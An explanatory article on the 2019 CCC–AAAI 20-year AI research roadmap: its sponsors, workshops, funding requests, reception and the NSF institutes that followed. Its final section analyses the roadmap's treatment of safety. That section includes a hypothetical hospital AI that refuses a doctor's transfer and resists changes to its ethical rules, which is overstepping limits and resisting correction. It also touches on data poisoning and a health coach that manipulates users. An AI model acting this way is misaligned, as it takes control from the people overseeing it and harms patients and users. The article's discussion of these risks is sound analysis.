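# The 2019 CCC–AAAI 20-Year AI Research Roadmap: Its Reception, Its Critics and Its Treatment of Safety

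## What did the roadmap propose, and who wrote it?

The 20-year AI roadmap is a plan for publicly funded research on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a planning body for computing research, released it on August 6, 2019. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Bart Selman of Cornell University led the work. In *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, Gil and Selman (2019) set research goals for 2040 and asked the federal government to pay for large research centers, shared data and software, and the training of many more AI specialists.

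### The sponsors and their audience

The CCC organizes long-range planning for computing research. It is a committee of the Computing Research Association, which represents American computing departments and laboratories. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic science, asked for such a body in March 2006 and has funded it ever since. According to the Computing Community Consortium's *About the CCC*, 132 doctoral programs wrote letters supporting the original proposal, and the CCC's leaders now hold a monthly call with the heads of the NSF's computing directorate. Under the NSF's terms, the association's board picks the CCC's chair and council members in consultation with an NSF official. Mackoul (2026), in *NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning*, announced a new grant that runs through 2030.

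AAAI is the field's scientific society, with more than 4,000 members in 2019. Gil was its president that year and Selman its president-elect.

Researchers who depend on public grants have a practical reason to write a roadmap together. Officials who design funding programs want to know which problems researchers consider important and ready for work, and a joint answer is more persuasive than separate requests. In slides from July 2019, the Computing Community Consortium (2019) named the agencies that mattered most to it: the NSF, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also presented robotics as a success story. Robotics researchers held four meetings in the summer of 2008, published a roadmap in May 2009 and talked at length with the agencies. In the summer of 2011, the government announced a National Robotics Initiative.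 The example shows what the organizers of the AI roadmap hoped for, though the order of events does not prove that the robotics roadmap caused the program, and the CCC had every reason to present it that way.

President Trump had also given them a new opportunity by recently signing an executive order on American leadership in AI. Wright (2019), in *Request Comments on Draft*, wrote on the CCC's blog that the roadmap should inform the research investments that the order had made a priority. The arrangement is somewhat circular, since the NSF pays the CCC to collect researchers' ambitions and the CCC then reports them to the NSF. The roadmap's opening pages disclose the NSF grants and note that the opinions are the authors' own.

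### How the organizers wrote it

The CCC approached AAAI's leadership, and the project began in the fall of 2018. Gil and Selman designed three workshops, one for each of the research areas that the roadmap was later organized around.

| Workshop | Dates | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated intelligence | November 14–15, 2018 | Marie desJardins, Ken Forbus |
| Meaningful interaction | January 8–9, 2019 | Kathy McKeown, Dan Weld |
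| Self-aware learning | January 17–18, 2019 | Tom Dietterich, Fei-Fei Li |

In all, 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners took part. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sent people, but university researchers far outnumbered them, which is relevant to the recommendations about who should receive funding. The participants discussed how AI might benefit society, which research problems stood in the way, and how far the field could get in five, ten and fifteen years. The workshop leaders edited a report on each meeting and circulated it for comment.

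Outsiders first saw the roadmap on January 28, 2019, at a town hall attended by more than 500 people at AAAI's annual conference. The CCC posted a draft of the executive summary on March 13 and the full 117-page draft on May 13. Comments were due by May 28, which left little time to review a document of that size, particularly for readers who had not been at the workshops. The organizers made changes before August, and the final list of recommendations included a separate entry on ethics and policy. The day after the release, Wright (2019) credited the roadmap to a year's work by more than 100 members of the research community in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released*.

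### The diagnosis: companies had the resources

The proposals responded to a problem Gil and Selman saw in how universities did AI research. Since the mid-1980s, they argued, most funding for basic research had come as short grants to small laboratories, each led by a single investigator. That was adequate while the field consisted mainly of algorithms and theory. But by 2019 progress depended on experiments with very large datasets, and companies had the data, special-purpose computers and engineers needed to run those experiments.

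They also kept much of it to themselves. Google's Knowledge Graph, the store of facts behind many of its search results, held about 1 billion entities and 70 billion statements about them. Academic researchers could neither use it freely nor build an equivalent. Google's sister company DeepMind had never released the neural network inside AlphaGo, its program for playing the board game Go. Companies also offered higher salaries, more computing power and more colleagues, so professors left for industry or split their time between the two. Universities struggled to replace them just as students were crowding into AI courses.

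The roadmap argues that taxpayers should not leave AI research to companies, because companies mostly pursue practical, near-term results. It says that advertising and product recommendation drove most of their AI research, which left long-term questions to universities. Speech recognition, for example, took about four decades of mostly academic work before it was ready for the market.

The shortage of resources is easy to believe. The division of labor is less convincing as stated, because AlphaGo, which the editors cited as something academics would love to study, was long-term research that a company had paid for. Some of the evidence is also weak. The findings came from the workshop discussions, and the one about talent doesn't include a count of the professors who had left.

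### Three research areas

*Integrated intelligence* is about combining abilities that researchers usually build separately, such as language, planning, memory and reasoning about causes. It also covers fitting a general system to one person or organization, and building open stores of everyday knowledge for machines to use. The workshops illustrated their aims with stories set in the future. In one, set in 2036, a small company's AI adviser picks up a news report of unrest in the Indonesian province of Riau. The company has no suppliers in Indonesia, but the system works out that the government will probably move security forces to Riau, leaving fewer to guard the Strait of Malacca, and that piracy there could delay the company's shipments. The managers line up other suppliers and routes before anything goes wrong. No single step is very hard for a person, but together they require knowledge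 of geography, politics and economics.

*Meaningful interaction* concerns how AI systems work with people, through speech, gesture and images as well as text, and how they help people deal with one another. The example is Susan, a tenant who comes home to an eviction notice giving her 24 hours to leave. She asks her assistant to find short-term housing. Her lease has eight months left, so the assistant asks whether something is wrong. It then finds her city's tenancy law, marks the passages on eviction, explains the ones she doesn't follow, and offers to put her in touch with legal aid and with people who have been through the same thing. It must keep the eviction private unless she agrees to share it.

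In *self-aware learning*, a program improves from data, as in other machine learning, but can also keep track of what it has learned, how certain that knowledge is and where it stops being valid. The term has nothing to do with consciousness. In one of the roadmap's stories, a city emergency office uses AI to evacuate 10 million people ahead of a hurricane. When the storm destroys sensors, the system fills in the missing data from neighboring ones. If it detects conditions beyond what it can handle, it falls back on other systems or hands control to human staff.

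### From a five-year milestone to a 2040 goal

For each topic within these areas, the participants wrote a "stretch goal" for 2040 and milestones, usually at 5, 10 and 15 years. One example is the work on representations, the internal forms in which a program stores what it has learned. A neural network might store the word "duck" as a list of 300 numbers. The list is useful for translation, but nothing in it explicitly records that a duck is a bird. Researchers wanted representations that a machine could both learn from data and reason with.

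- **After 5 years:** robots learn complicated tasks, made up of smaller ones, from demonstration and practice in simulated worlds. Handling and assembling objects comes first, because it would be useful right away.
- **After 10 years:** the methods extend to social and mental life, for instance in conversational programs with broad competence that learn from examples and spoken or written instruction.
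- **After 15 years:** a system can read a textbook, work the exercises and prepare new teaching material suited to the student.
- **By 2040:** AI systems understand ordinary language, converse about the physical and social worlds, learn from instruction and teach in their turn.

The milestones progress from objects to people to books, and an outsider could easily check the textbook one. Others are harder to check. One ten-year milestone for integrated intelligence is that AI systems "will combine a broad spectrum of components and learning mechanisms," which is so vague that a generous judge could have considered it met when the roadmap was published. A few milestones include numbers. The participants wanted users' interaction with AI systems to account for at least 20 percent of the systems' maintenance and extension after five years, and at least 80 percent after ten, without an engineer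 having to redesign anything.

### The funding proposals

The roadmap's most expensive requests were for two new kinds of institution. A national AI research center would bring several universities together to study one broad theme, such as trustworthy AI or assistive robots. A mission-driven laboratory would place AI researchers in a working setting such as a hospital or school.

| | National AI research center | Mission-driven AI laboratory |
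|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $100 million a year | About $100 million a year for AI research, with separate money for operations |
| Duration | At least 10 years | Several decades |
| Researchers | 100 full-time faculty, 50 visiting fellows | 50 permanent researchers, 50 visitors from the centers |
| Engineers | 200 | 100–200 |
| Others | 500 students | 100 subject experts and support staff |

These are large numbers for academic AI. The Allen Institute for AI, a privately funded laboratory in Seattle that Gil and Selman cited as a small-scale model, had a little over 40 senior researchers and 60 support staff. A single center would cost at least $1 billion over ten years, close to the $1.1 billion they cited as the cost of LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves. But spread over 850 people, the budget comes to under $120,000 each a year, and it also has to pay for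 computing, the lack of which was part of the original complaint.

The editors did not say how many centers or laboratories they wanted, so nobody can work out a total. It is also unclear how long the laboratories were meant to last, because the detailed chapter gives several decades and the executive summary gives one.

The 20-Year Roadmap found no existing model in AI for its proposed laboratories, so it drew on physics, citing the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, which had more than 1,500 staff and visitors and a yearly budget above $430 million. An "AI-ready" hospital would let researchers test systems alongside doctors and current patients, whereas most researchers had only old records to work with. The proposal acknowledges difficulties, including whether a patient could opt out and what would happen if this were the only hospital in a city neighborhood or a rural area.

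The shared resources would include data sets, software, robot testbeds and a public counterpart to companies' knowledge graphs, all under open licenses. Smaller research groups would gain most from them. The editors also proposed long-running competitions modeled on RoboCup, the robot soccer league, whose participants rewrite the rules each year to push research forward.

The roadmap proposed workforce training from primary school through professional certificates. This included fellowships to keep young researchers in universities, efforts to recruit women and minorities, and retraining for workers whose technical jobs were disappearing. Besides researchers, the editors wanted many more engineers to run AI systems and technicians to collect, label and clean the data. They did not estimate what any of this would cost. They insisted that the new institutions must not take money from existing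 grant programs, which should also grow. To show that the US had competition, they cited commitments of €3 billion in Germany, €1.5 billion in France and £1 billion in Britain, and China's plans to spend billions.

### Safety, alignment and long-term risk

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. Gil and Selman used the term to mean reliable engineering, which produces systems that resist failure, behave predictably and let people monitor and control them. Many safety researchers also include the problem of keeping control of systems far more capable than today's, and perhaps more capable than people.

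Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend or value. For example, a video site might program its software to maximize viewing time, and the software might do so by promoting videos that viewers later regret watching. Making the software more reliable would not help, because it would already be working as designed. The roadmap's discussion of aligning AI with human values mostly concerns ethical and social norms.

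Long-term AI risk is the possibility of severe or irreversible harm from systems much more capable than those of 2019. How urgent it seems depends partly on when one expects such systems, and the roadmap's editors did not expect them soon. They wrote that even after twenty years of the research they proposed, AI would be "far from having general intelligent capabilities."

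## How did researchers, the press and policymakers respond?

Most of the published response to the roadmap came from people who had helped write it or from their employers, and was favorable. Nobody seems to have published a full-length critique. Federal spending is a better guide to policymakers' views. The NSF soon began to fund AI institutes that resembled the centers the roadmap proposed but were a small fraction of the size.

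### Researchers

The January 2019 town hall at AAAI's conference in Honolulu had about 50 minutes of presentation and 50 minutes of questions. In the published account, *AI Roadmap is Presented to the Community at the AAAI Conference*, CCC director Drobnis (2019) called the feedback "extremely positive" about the need for a roadmap. She singled out a comment by Ed Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that apply human specialists' rules and facts), who said the field needed "an army of AI stars, not just a platoon." Drobnis took him to mean that universities would struggle to train enough people under current conditions.

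The town hall is weak evidence that researchers supported the roadmap's most expensive request, the national research centers. Researchers can easily agree that their own field needs a plan, particularly one that asks for more money. The audience had also seen a much vaguer plan than the final one. *Developing a 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US* (Gil, Selman and colleagues, 2019), the slides for the evening, proposed a shared national AI platform, larger and longer grants, broader education, and work on policy and ethics, but did not mention national research centers or put a price on anything. The centers entered the executive summary in March, and the figure of $100 million a year for each was in slides that Gil and Selman dated May 2.

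A year later, the organizers presented the finished roadmap to a broader scientific audience at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) meeting in Seattle. Drobnis moderated, and Selman spoke alongside Dan Lopresti of Lehigh University, which had advertised the session. The account again comes from the CCC's blog, but this time it includes two awkward questions from the audience.

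One person asked where the computing power for future AI would come from. According to *CCC @ AAAS 2020* (Douglas, 2020), Selman replied that researchers didn't need faster processors if they had enough of them working in parallel. He compared processors to neurons, which are slow individually but powerful in large numbers. His answer is reasonable as engineering, but more processors cost more money, and according to the roadmap itself, universities couldn't afford the computing they needed.

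Another audience member asked how researchers could prevent misuse. Selman said that AI inherently has good and bad uses, that society must work to align it with human values, and that government grants should keep addressing ethics and long-term effects. He also said students were taking an interest in the ethical questions. None of this would stop somebody who wanted to misuse a system. The two questions show that people outside the project had doubts that its organizers could answer only in general terms, though two questions can't represent the views of a whole audience.

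### The press

The technology news site VentureBeat published two pieces on the roadmap in March 2019. Both covered the draft executive summary, because the full draft did not come out until May.

The first, in VentureBeat, was a straightforward news report. It listed the main proposals, including lifelong personal assistants and national laboratories, and quoted at length from the passage on universities' lack of resources. The reporter interviewed Drobnis by phone and quoted Selman, who argued at the town hall that researchers should act early because, if they didn't address AI's challenges, "others will and might force things on us that we actually don't like." The article did not quote any researcher from outside the project. It criticized only President Trump's American AI Initiative, which it called "somewhat vague and less than substantive."

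The article also did not mention the summary's call for fair and trustworthy systems. It described self-aware learning as AI "that can learn by example," which is true of most machine learning and leaves out the self-awareness.

The second piece, by Kyle Wiggers in VentureBeat, was more skeptical. He compared the CCC's picture of helpful assistants to similar forecasts from Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, and Helen Greiner, a cofounder of the robot company iRobot. He called these "lovely predictions" but wrote that a "far grimmer reality" might follow if the industry ignored the obstacles. In one survey, nearly three-quarters of consumers were wary of riding in self-driving cars. Forecasters expected automation to eliminate as many as 75 million jobs by 2025, with the gains going disproportionately to highly skilled workers.

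Wiggers aimed this at the industry in general, and the roadmap was one example of its optimism. The only solution he attributed to the CCC was national laboratories that would give researchers more resources, which would not obviously help with lost jobs or public distrust. This was a little unfair to the organizers, because their March summary had also proposed retraining workers and making AI behave responsibly.

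Coverage of the final version in August is harder to find. The library news site infoDOCKET reprinted Wright's announcement. Gil's own institute at the University of Southern California published a friendly interview with her, Dawson's *Glimpsing into the Future of AI*. Asked whether people were right to worry about AI, Gil said her first concern was the people who deploy and operate the systems, rather than the systems themselves.

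ACM SIGAI, a professional group for AI researchers, also pointed readers to the roadmap's website in *AI Revolution or Evolution*. The same sentence pointed them to "an interesting industry response" from Intel. The passages that followed discussed the need for a national AI strategy after Trump's executive order and did not mention the roadmap, although the introductory wording suggests that Intel was answering it.

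### The NSF's research institutes

On October 8, 2019, two months after the roadmap's release, the NSF and four other federal bodies invited universities to apply for National AI Research Institutes. The institutes program is the policy that the roadmap is most likely to have influenced.

The organizers knew whom they had to persuade. Their January slides included a chart of the officials who led federal AI policy, among them Erwin Gianchandani and Henry Kautz of the NSF. Both men later sent emails announcing NSF's AI research institutes. In *NSF news*, Gianchandani wrote that the program came "on the heels of a recent community visioning effort for AI research." Kautz thanked the scientific community for helping to shape the program. In its formal call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019), NSF wrote that "visioning activities in the scientific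 community" had informed the government's June 2019 AI research plan, which justified the institutes.

None of these phrases names the roadmap, although Douglas later wrote that the NSF had cited it in the call. The roadmap is the obvious candidate, and it probably helped, but it is unclear how much. Gianchandani also credited the executive order and the June plan. The NSF could hardly have lined up its partners and about $200 million in the two months after August, so its officials must have started planning while the roadmap was still a draft.

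Some of the research topics are similar too. Under "Foundations of Machine Learning," the NSF asked whether researchers could combine symbols with the lists of numbers that neural networks use, and how a system might learn causes rather than just correlations. Both questions were prominent in the roadmap's chapter on self-aware learning, but they were also common in the field, so the similarity doesn't show that the roadmap influenced the NSF. Other themes, such as agriculture, chemical manufacturing and physics, had more to do with the agencies and NSF divisions that were sharing the cost.

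Most of the first seven institutes, announced in August 2020, applied AI to a particular field. The institute for trustworthy AI, led by the University of Oklahoma, studied weather and coastal hazards. Others worked on classroom learning, new molecules, physics and, in two cases, farming and food. The remaining institute, led by the University of Texas at Austin, worked on machine learning theory. When NSF (2020) announced the awards, the Computing Research Association reprinted the press release with an introduction linking the awards to the roadmap. The press release itself did not mention the roadmap.

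The gap in money was enormous:

| | Center proposed in the roadmap | NSF institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $100 million | Up to $4 million |
| Initial duration | At least 10 years | 4–5 years |
| Total over that time | At least $1 billion | Up to $20 million |

Each institute therefore got at most 4% of the yearly budget that Gil and Selman wanted for a center. According to them, China was planning at least four AI centers at $50 million a year each, more than twelve times the yearly budget of an American institute. A five-year award also could not pay for the permanent staff of a mission-driven laboratory, the roadmap's other big request.

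Wright (2019), writing for the CCC in *New NSF Solicitation for National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes!*, called the institutes "considerably less ambitious" than the roadmap's centers, said this was unsurprising given the budget, and hoped they might be a "down-payment." The awards were still large by the NSF's standards. Kautz pointed out that each was twice the size of the Expeditions grants from the agency's computing directorate.

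NSF's AI institutes program grew to 25 institutes, at a total cost of about $500 million over their first five years, according to *NSF's National AI Institutes*, an article in AAAI's *AI Magazine*. The whole network therefore received roughly $100 million a year, which is what the roadmap had budgeted for one center. In July 2025, NSF announced another $100 million for five institutes and a hub to connect the network, with help from Capital One and Intel. There were then 29 institutes, according to Granted AI's *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes*, a blog post for grant applicants. The expansion spread the money across more universities and subjects, but it did not produce anything like the 850-person centers that Gil and Selman had designed. If they were right that progress required concentrating people and equipment in one place, adding small institutes would not make up for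 the lack of such centers.

### The security commission and Congress

The roadmap also reached the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defense. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, obtained the commission's records through a freedom-of-information request. The records include the January slides, the March summary and the May slides.

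In the May slides, Gil and Selman compared their request to the Apollo program, the Hubble telescope and the Human Genome Project. They wrote that most of those had been high-risk investments, whereas investments in AI would be "low-risk high-return." That was a strange promise for a twenty-year research plan, since nobody knew which methods would work.

The commission had the slides but may not have used them. In a later call for proposals, NSF cited the commission as a supporter of the AI institutes. This doesn't show that the roadmap influenced NSF through the commission, because the institutes program was already under way and the commission had plenty of other advice.

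The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, set up a coordinated federal research program. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) wrote that it and its parent association had given "significant input" to the people drafting the law. This is plausible, since advising policymakers is a large part of the CCC's work, but it is the CCC's own account of its influence, and it credits the two organizations' advice rather than the roadmap.

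The act also ordered a task force on a National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers who don't work at large companies. The resource closely resembles the open platforms and facilities that Gil and Selman had recommended. The NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced the task force's members in June 2021, and the CCC mentioned the roadmap again when it reported the news on its blog. More than four years later, the NSF was still looking for someone to run the resource, in a competition that Granted AI put at $35 million, enough to fund one of the roadmap's centers for about four months.

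Senator Charles Schumer wanted to spend much more. In November 2019, ACM SIGAI noted, he proposed a new agency with $100 billion over five years for basic AI research. Like the roadmap's editors, he argued that the government should fund research that American companies wouldn't. He may have reached that view independently, since worry about China was widespread in Washington and was one of his stated reasons.

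### Did the research priorities hold up?

The most serious objection to the roadmap's research agenda is that the organizers underestimated how far AI could get by training large neural networks on more data with more computing power. In their March summary, they complained that excitement about "data-rich machine learning" was drawing professors, students and courses away from the rest of the field. They wanted more work on stores of knowledge that machines could reason with, and on combining separately built abilities into one system.

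On March 13, 2019, the day the CCC posted that summary, the computer scientist Rich Sutton published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson." He argued that researchers like to build their knowledge of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but that progress then stalls and simpler methods do better by using search and learning on much more powerful computers. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton did not mention the roadmap, but if he was right, a large public effort to assemble knowledge for machines would have been a poor use of money.

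Later events mostly supported his view. In her 2019 interview with Dawson, Gil asked what it would take for a voice assistant to understand "What is a mother?" and why it should remind someone of their mother's birthday. Language models can now explain both, having learned to do so mainly from huge amounts of text. They can also work through textbook exercises and write lessons for a particular student, which the roadmap had set as a goal for about 2034. In a talk that Selman delivered for her at the AAAS meeting, Gil suggested that scientists could be using AI systems as research assistants by 2035, but many were already doing so by 2025.

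Selman later emphasized the success of large-scale learning in *The State of AI* (Selman, 2024), his slides for the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF. He credited deep learning with transforming vision, translation, decision making and language, and described "an incredible acceleration of progress." He still presented the roadmap to the board, five years after its release.

In "The Next Decade in AI" (2020), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that networks trained on text lacked a dependable model of the world and could lose track of something as simple as how many objects were on a table. He proposed combining learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning, much as the roadmap's editors had recommended. Bigger models have since overcome many of the failures he described and can reason through long problems in mathematics and programming. His point about reliability has held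 up better, since models in 2026 still state falsehoods with confidence and sometimes fail on a slightly altered version of a problem they have just solved.

The roadmap was arguably also right about integration. Today's models search databases, run code and send their proofs to separate checking programs, so the most capable systems combine different parts. However, the central model has usually learned how to use those parts, whereas the workshops had imagined researchers designing much more of the structure themselves. On balance, the organizers chose a sensible goal but were too confident in one of the methods for reaching it.

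The roadmap's warning about universities has held up much better. Gil told Dawson that without investment on the scale of the Human Genome Project, it would take "a very long time to get to the next level of AI capabilities." Companies made that investment, and they owned the resulting systems. If Sutton is right that progress depends mainly on computing power, university researchers who can't afford much of it will have trouble contributing, however good their ideas are.

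## What did the roadmap say about trust, ethics and safety?

Gil and Selman discuss safety mostly under other names. The research chapters cover trust and ethics at length, but they define AI safety in a single bullet point in the recommendations for training workers.

### Trustworthy learning

The most technical treatment is a part of the self-aware learning chapter called "Trustworthy Learning." It begins with what the designers of a machine-learning system usually take for granted. One of its examples is a medical system that learns from patients at a university hospital and then goes into use at a Veterans Administration hospital. Suppose it diagnoses lung disease. Its designers would normally assume that:

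- the university's patients are a fair sample of the people the system will diagnose;
- the hospital measured and labeled its data accurately, so that patients whose records say pneumonia really had it;
- they have formulated the problem properly;
- an accurate model exists among those the program can choose from, and the program can find it.

The system may misdiagnose patients because of its data even if nobody made a mistake. Patients at a veterans' hospital are older on average and mostly men, so a symptom that pointed to one disease at the university may point to another there. If a new disease starts to spread, the system will have no category for it and will probably assign those patients to a disease in its training data. Researchers call this the open category problem. Gil and Selman conceded that training data rarely represent real conditions fully.

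A badly formulated problem is worse. Many learning methods treat cases as independent, which is wrong for an infectious disease, because one patient's diagnosis changes the odds for the next. More data of the same kind won't fix this, and the designers may have to reformulate the problem to account for past cases.

An attacker could also alter the training records so that the system learns false patterns, tamper with the software, or change one patient's scan before the system reads it. People can game a system without breaking into it. A clinic that earns more for treating severe cases might exaggerate symptoms in its records, much as sellers in the roadmap's example try to push their products up a recommendation list.

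The last threat is complexity. Neither programmers nor doctors can directly understand a large neural network, so they may not notice when one of these other things has gone wrong.

The simplest of the four remedies is to keep complete control of the system and its data. Locking down the hospital's records and software would prevent most cyberattacks and some bias in data collection. But it would do nothing about older patients or a new disease, and the editors doubted it was possible in many settings, since data has to come from the outside world.

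Another remedy is to make systems more robust. Engineers design a bridge to carry more than the load they expect, and AI researchers would like a similar margin of safety, so that moderate differences between the two hospitals' patients would not ruin the diagnoses. Researchers could make a model depend on its inputs in simpler ways, which gives an attacker less to exploit. They could also use game theory to deal with people who game the system, by working out what each person stands to gain.

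In the "detect and repair" approach, the system monitors incoming data for signs that an assumption has failed. If it finds patients who fit no known disease, it tries to learn the new category from one or a few cases. If it detects that it is in a different kind of hospital, it identifies what the old and new hospitals have in common and keeps the knowledge that still applies. Good records of where data came from would help. When the hospital replaces a scanner, for instance, the system could learn to convert the new readings to the old scale instead of treating every patient as unusual.

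The remaining remedy is to quantify, interpret and explain. Researchers would replace the complex model with one that a doctor can follow, and the system would report a confidence level for each diagnosis so that the doctor knows which ones to ignore.

These are sensible proposals, but the last two did not yet work together. Repair depends on learning from very few examples and transferring knowledge between settings, and Gil and Selman called measuring uncertainty in those situations "completely unexplored." The hospital's system might therefore learn a new disease from one patient without a sound way to show the doctor how reliable the result is. The workshop participants wanted uncertainty measures for every form of data shift within ten years. By 2040, every AI system was supposed to keep a model of its own competence and detect when its robustness would break down.

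### Values, control, explanation and persuasion

The chapter on meaningful interaction covers trust from the user's side. For each of four topics, the participants set milestones on the way to 2040:

| Topic | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values | Systems consider ethical requirements when pursuing goals | Systems weigh conflicting norms | Systems reason broadly about the ethics of their own and others' actions |
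| User control | Users can correct undesirable behavior | Systems convey uncertainty and let users intervene | Systems tell users about significant changes in their behavior |
| Explanation | Systems give short explanations that people understand | Systems compare options by confidence and risk, and users' trust measurably rises | Untrained people can understand a new system from its explanations |
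| Persuasion | Systems follow ethical guidelines when knowingly persuading users | Systems warn users of persuasion that goes against their preferences | Systems detect and control malicious persuasion |

The roadmap's examples of human values are mostly about everyday manners. A system should know that it may be fine to borrow someone's pen but not their coffee mug, and that "what are you doing?" calls for a different answer when the boss asks. For harder cases, the participants expected society to write guidelines and regulations that AI systems would reason about.

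People disagree about values, and the participants recognized this difficulty when they discussed online forums. They pointed out that one community's idea of a civil conversation may not suit another. They also asked what a system should do in a community that wants to spread false health information, but left the question open. The milestones for human values do not settle it either, and they include no test of whether a system reasons well about ethics. Two judges with different values could therefore disagree about whether the same system had met the milestones.

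The roadmap illustrates user control with a story about a materials scientist who notices that her team's AI system is relying on a weak causal link. She tells it to ignore the link, and the next experiment succeeds. The participants wanted users to be able to correct systems this way when the stakes are high, too. They considered developers accountable for what their systems do, and called for review boards to oversee research in industry as well as in universities.

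The ten-year milestone for explanation is flawed because a developer could meet it by making explanations longer. Participants wanted explanations to raise people's trust measurably, but on the next page they cited research showing that an explanation's length alone affects whether people believe an AI system. A better target would be whether people trust the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which is close to the learning chapter's goal. The workshops also disagreed about timing, with the interaction workshop expecting systems to explain machine-learning algorithms concisely after five years and the learning workshop expecting algorithms that "explain their actions effectively" after fifteen.

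The roadmap's example of persuasion is a robot health coach that helps people change their habits and gains their trust. The company that runs it then uses that trust to sell them expensive meal plans they don't need. The participants asked, "Whose interests does the AI serve and how would one really know?"

The five-year milestone covered only systems that *knowingly* try to persuade. If a company programmed the coach to maximize sales, the coach might learn to pressure lonely customers without anyone having intended it. Another five-year milestone in the same chapter was for AI systems to generate persuasive arguments tailored to shared experiences and goals. This was meant for teamwork, but the same ability would also be useful to the meal-plan company.

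### Who corrects a system that maintains itself?

User control may conflict with one of the goals for integrated intelligence. The best AI systems of 2019 took hundreds or thousands of engineers to build and maintain, which nobody could afford for a personal assistant meant to last a lifetime. The participants therefore wanted systems to monitor their own performance and, by 2040, to maintain themselves for years with "little to no intervention by human designers." After 15 years, there would be no routine inspections, and support staff would come only when the system or its users requested them.

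The two goals are partly compatible, because much of the maintenance was supposed to happen through ordinary use. A doctor who corrects the diagnostic system would also be maintaining it. But each doctor sees one patient at a time, so if the system slowly got worse at diagnosing women across a dozen hospitals, the doctors might not notice. Routine inspections are meant to catch this sort of problem. The system could alert someone, but only if it detected that it was failing, and Gil and Selman had already acknowledged that researchers mostly didn't know how to give it that ability.

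The order of the milestones makes this worse, because systems would update themselves after ten years but would not have to tell users about significant changes in their behavior until five years later. The learning chapter also contradicts the plan to end inspections, since participants there wrote that "for the foreseeable future human judgment and oversight will be required" throughout the life of any complex system. Separate workshops produced the chapters, which probably explains the mismatch, but the editors kept both statements.

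The roadmap's 2040 goal for human values creates a further conflict. AI systems would behave ethically and also "act to prevent" unethical behavior by people and other AI systems. Suppose a doctor in an overcrowded hospital moves a dying patient out of intensive care to make room for someone more likely to survive, and the hospital's AI system judges this to be wrong. It could object, alert a supervisor or refuse to carry out the transfer. If it refuses, the doctor is no longer in control of it. If the doctor then tries to change its ethical rules, it might judge that to be unethical too and try to prevent it.

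The participants may have meant something gentler. They wanted systems to discuss complicated ethical cases with people, and in one story a diabetic woman's health assistant contacts her physician only with her permission. A system that only discusses and advises leaves people in charge, but preventing an action goes much further than advising against it. The goals should have included a rule for whether a user's correction or the system's ethical judgment takes priority.

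### Was safety everywhere or nowhere?

Gil and Selman based their recommendations on six findings. Finding V was that companies had rushed new AI to market before applying systems engineering and safety design principles or considering the effects on society. Organizations were already using it in criminal justice and to help decide who got credit, jobs and college places. The editors wanted researchers to identify settings where AI might do more harm than good, and to do this as part of AI research from the start rather than analyze the damage afterwards.

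The roadmap argued that this research belonged in universities, where computer scientists can work with social scientists and humanities scholars. Professors asking for university funding had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but companies also have a clear reason not to look very hard for settings in which their products do harm.

The roadmap's table of contents doesn't list a research program on safety, though Finding V might lead a reader to expect one. The roadmap defines AI safety as reliable engineering under workforce training, in a passage on ethics and policy as subjects for interdisciplinary study. The definition appears alongside bullet points on ethics, privacy, policy and trust. The passage has no 2040 goal or milestones. Its practical proposal is to build measuring instruments into AI systems so that officials can write better rules and check compliance.

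A defender of the roadmap could reply that safety runs through the plan. The work on uncertainty, robustness and user control is safety research by the editors' own definition. The editors also suggested trust and responsibility as the theme of a national research center, expected the mission-driven laboratories to test systems for safety before broad adoption, and wanted ethics and safety taught in ordinary computer science courses. The robotics milestones include industry-wide safety and security standards within ten years. There is a good argument for spreading the work out like this, because if safety researchers sit in a separate program, developers can build the system first and consult them later, which was the complaint in Finding V.

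But agencies fund programs, and without its own program, safety research has to compete for money with the other goals of each program. A center for assistive robots could spend nearly all its money on making robots more capable and still claim to be working on safety. Nobody would be responsible for combining the separate pieces of safety work, either. One team might improve the diagnostic system's uncertainty estimates and another its explanations, but neither might check whether doctors made fewer mistakes when they used both. The term "trustworthy AI" could also cover almost anything, as the NSF's weather institute later showed.

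The roadmap includes substantial safety research, but it did little to ensure that anyone would fund it as such. A center on trust and responsibility was one example among many, so an agency could have followed the plan faithfully without choosing it.

### What changed between the drafts

In the March summary, Gil and Selman wrote that the spread of AI had exposed a need for "fair and trustworthy" systems. By May, they had added "explainable" and "secure" to the list, along with a warning about the vulnerability of AI systems, and both additions remained in the final version. All three versions treated AI safety engineering as a subject for interdisciplinary study.

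The August version of the roadmap gave ethics much more attention than the May version. In May, Finding V already included a call to think about harm before deployment. In August, the editors added calls to support this work as an integral part of AI research and to identify settings where AI does more harm than good. They dropped a sentence describing the spread of AI as a success story for the field, and added a concern about who makes decisions and for whom. In the recommendations, they now insisted on designing ethics into AI systems from the start.

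Some of the changes were practical. In Gil and Selman's May draft, the mission-driven laboratories would do "operational testing" of AI systems. The revised roadmap changed this to testing for safety, security and reliability. It also added a paragraph on ethical problems to the description of the AI-ready hospital and required the organizers of AI competitions to take ethics into account.

In the most thoughtful revision, the editors gave measurement a supporting role. In May, they had proposed using measurements of AI systems as the basis for new laws on responsibility and accountability, but by August they had decided that a single measure could easily miss complicated effects. For example, a hospital that judged its diagnostic system only by accuracy might not notice that doctors had stopped checking the results.

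The definition of AI safety hardly changed at all. The editors deleted an "etc." and otherwise left the wording alone.

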